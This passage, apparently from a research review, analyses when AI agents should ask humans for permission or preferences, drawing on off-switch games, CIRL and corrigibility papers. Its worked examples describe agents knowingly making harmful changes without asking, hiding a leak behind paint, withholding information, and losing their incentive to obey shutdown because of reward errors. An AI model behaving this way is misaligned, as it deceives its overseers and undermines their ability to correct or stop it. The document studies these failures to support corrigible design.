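If the executive treats a request for oversight as a formality, the request doesn't change this estimate, and the executive lets the rewrite go ahead. Asking would achieve nothing and carry a penalty of 100, so the agent doesn't ask and makes a change that it knows will cause login failures.

Now suppose the agent and the executive both understand that the agent asks only when it has found a problem. The executive can then infer from a request that the rewrite is harmful, and an executive who cares about reliability will stop it. The agent isn't sure that this executive cares about reliability, but asking is worthwhile if the probability that they do is above 100/840, or about 12%. In the example that probability is 50%, and the shared understanding is worth an average of 96 points per proposal.

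Tong's main result is that when requests are credible, the decision to ask doesn't depend on how likely the executive thought harm was. When they aren't credible, the executive steps in only if they already thought the probability of harm was above about 34%. Below that level, harm occurs that the agent knows about and the executive would want to prevent. Tong calls this region of the model a "slab" of avoidable harm.

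Requests stay credible only if the agent doesn't also ask about sound proposals. If it asked about every proposal, the executive would learn nothing from a request, and the expected value would return to 49. The constant approval requests that Mitchell and colleagues describe could have this effect.

An executive who ignores requests may still learn from accidents. In the warehouse example, 90% of harmful proposals lead to an accident that a sound one would never cause, so the first accident shows that the proposal was harmful. The agent could also make a request that the executive will ignore, so that the executive takes the next one seriously. However, the model assumes that the person eventually sees every outcome they care about, so it leaves out harm that stays hidden, such as a leak behind fresh paint.

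### Asking about preferences before acting

An agent can also ask what the person wants. Liang, Kruk and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback*, analyse an agent that carries out T tasks for one user. A fraction f of the tasks are ambiguous, which means that even the best guess has at least some fixed chance of being wrong. If the agent never asks before acting, its expected number of errors grows in proportion to fT. If it asks k questions about each ambiguous task, and each question divides the remaining possibilities evenly among m answers, the errors on those tasks are at most proportional to

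fT / mᵏ

Suppose 200 of 1,000 tasks are ambiguous and the agent guesses wrong on half of them. If it never asks, it makes 100 errors. Each yes-or-no question halves the limit on errors, so three questions reduce it to an eighth.

This result assumes that preferences don't change and that the user answers correctly. If preferences do change, an agent that learned the old ones may see no ambiguity and stop asking. Liang and colleagues tested this on household tasks with language models playing the users.

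| Agent | Success before preferences changed | Success after |
|---|---|---|
| No memory | 32.3% | 44.8% |
| Asks before acting | 54.1% | 35.7% |
| Asks before acting and accepts corrections | 70.5% | 68.8% |

After the change, the agent that only asked beforehand did worse than one with no memory. In online shopping tasks, it still did much better than the agent with no memory (56% against 27%), so outdated preferences don't always hurt performance this much. Corrections helped in both settings, but the simulated users could tell when the agent had made a mistake.

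### Relying on known observations and rational play

Garber and colleagues assume that both sides know the rules of the game, including how each side's observations arise. A real assistant may not know what the person saw. *Human Control* (2023) gives a set of conditions under which an agent in an assistance game reliably shuts down when it should. One condition is that the agent knows the person's observations. An agent that has to guess those observations needs a belief model, and the model carries the same risk of error as when the agent learns from feedback.

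Some of the results hold even when the person is less rational. Garber and colleagues consider a person who draws no conclusion from the assistant's decision to wait. In both file-deletion examples, this person makes the same choices as before, so the assistant still does best to run some code without asking. But giving this person more information can now lower the payoff. For the original off-switch game, *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) gives the robot's best choice for any beliefs and any pattern of human error.

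The machine can also misread a person who acts sensibly. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, describe a robot helping someone build one of two shapes from blocks. A block on the side is the only good next move for the shape the person wants. For the other shape, a block on the side and a block on top are equally good. If the robot initially gives the wanted shape probability b and assumes that the person acts as if building alone, a block on the side raises that probability to

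2b / (1 + b)

If b is 25%, it rises only to 40%, and the robot completes the wrong shape. No move by the person would prevent this. A robot that expects the person to choose informative moves would reason that someone who wanted the other shape would have put the block on top, so it would build the right shape. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac argue that this gives people more control even if the robot's model of them is wrong. But the robot would misread someone who wanted the other shape and happened to put a block on the side.

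### When the machine learned its objective from aliased feedback

The assumption of a shared objective is the hardest to keep. The home-repair agent learned from the owner's approval that painting over a leak scores 7 and fixing it scores 5. If it takes these scores for the owner's real values, it finds no ambiguity to ask about, no harm to warn about, and nothing to gain from waiting for permission. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) gives examples in which errors in the reward function remove a machine's incentive to follow shutdown instructions.

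The case for acting without permission is also unreliable here. Suppose legacy code on version 2.0 leaves sensitive files in place, an outcome worth −13 to the person. During training, people didn't notice the files, so the assistant learned a value of −1. It still runs legacy code without asking, and the true expected payoff is now −1.25. If it always waited, a person who knew the true values would refuse every time and get 0.

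Hiding information also becomes harder to justify, because a list with missing entries looks the same whether the assistant removed incompatible versions or followed a faulty objective. Emmons and colleagues suggest that future systems could disclose when they interfere and let users override the interference.

The value of asking survives if the agent stays uncertain. The owner's approval of dry walls fits two accounts of their values: a repair is worth 10 and a paint job −10, or both are worth 8. Suppose the agent gives the first account probability w. After costs,

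repair: 7w + 5(1 − w) = 5 + 2w

paint: −11w + 7(1 − w) = 7 − 18w

The agent will fix the pipe if w is above 10%. At exactly 10%, both jobs are worth 5.2, while an agent that knew the answer could always get 7, so a question that revealed the answer would be worth 1.8 points. The owner doesn't need to look behind the plaster to say whether they would mind a hidden leak. But if the agent asked whether a finished job looks good, the owner would only give the same approval as before.

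A developer could also make deference independent of the learned task reward. In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, Nayebi (2025) gives an agent five separate scores. Waiting for the person has the most weight, followed by keeping the off switch working, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects and doing the task. The agent waits whether or not it knows more than the person, so the reversals that Garber and colleagues found do not occur.

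Nayebi also proves that an agent can always defer and still leave people worse off. Permission protects the owner only if they know what they are agreeing to, so the agent needs to tell them that it plans to paint over a leak. Nayebi shows that if the agent learns its scores imperfectly, the upper limit on its chance of breaking a safety rule grows with the largest error in those scores. If the people who taught it to tell the truth couldn't check its claims about the pipe, that error could stay large no matter how much feedback they gave.
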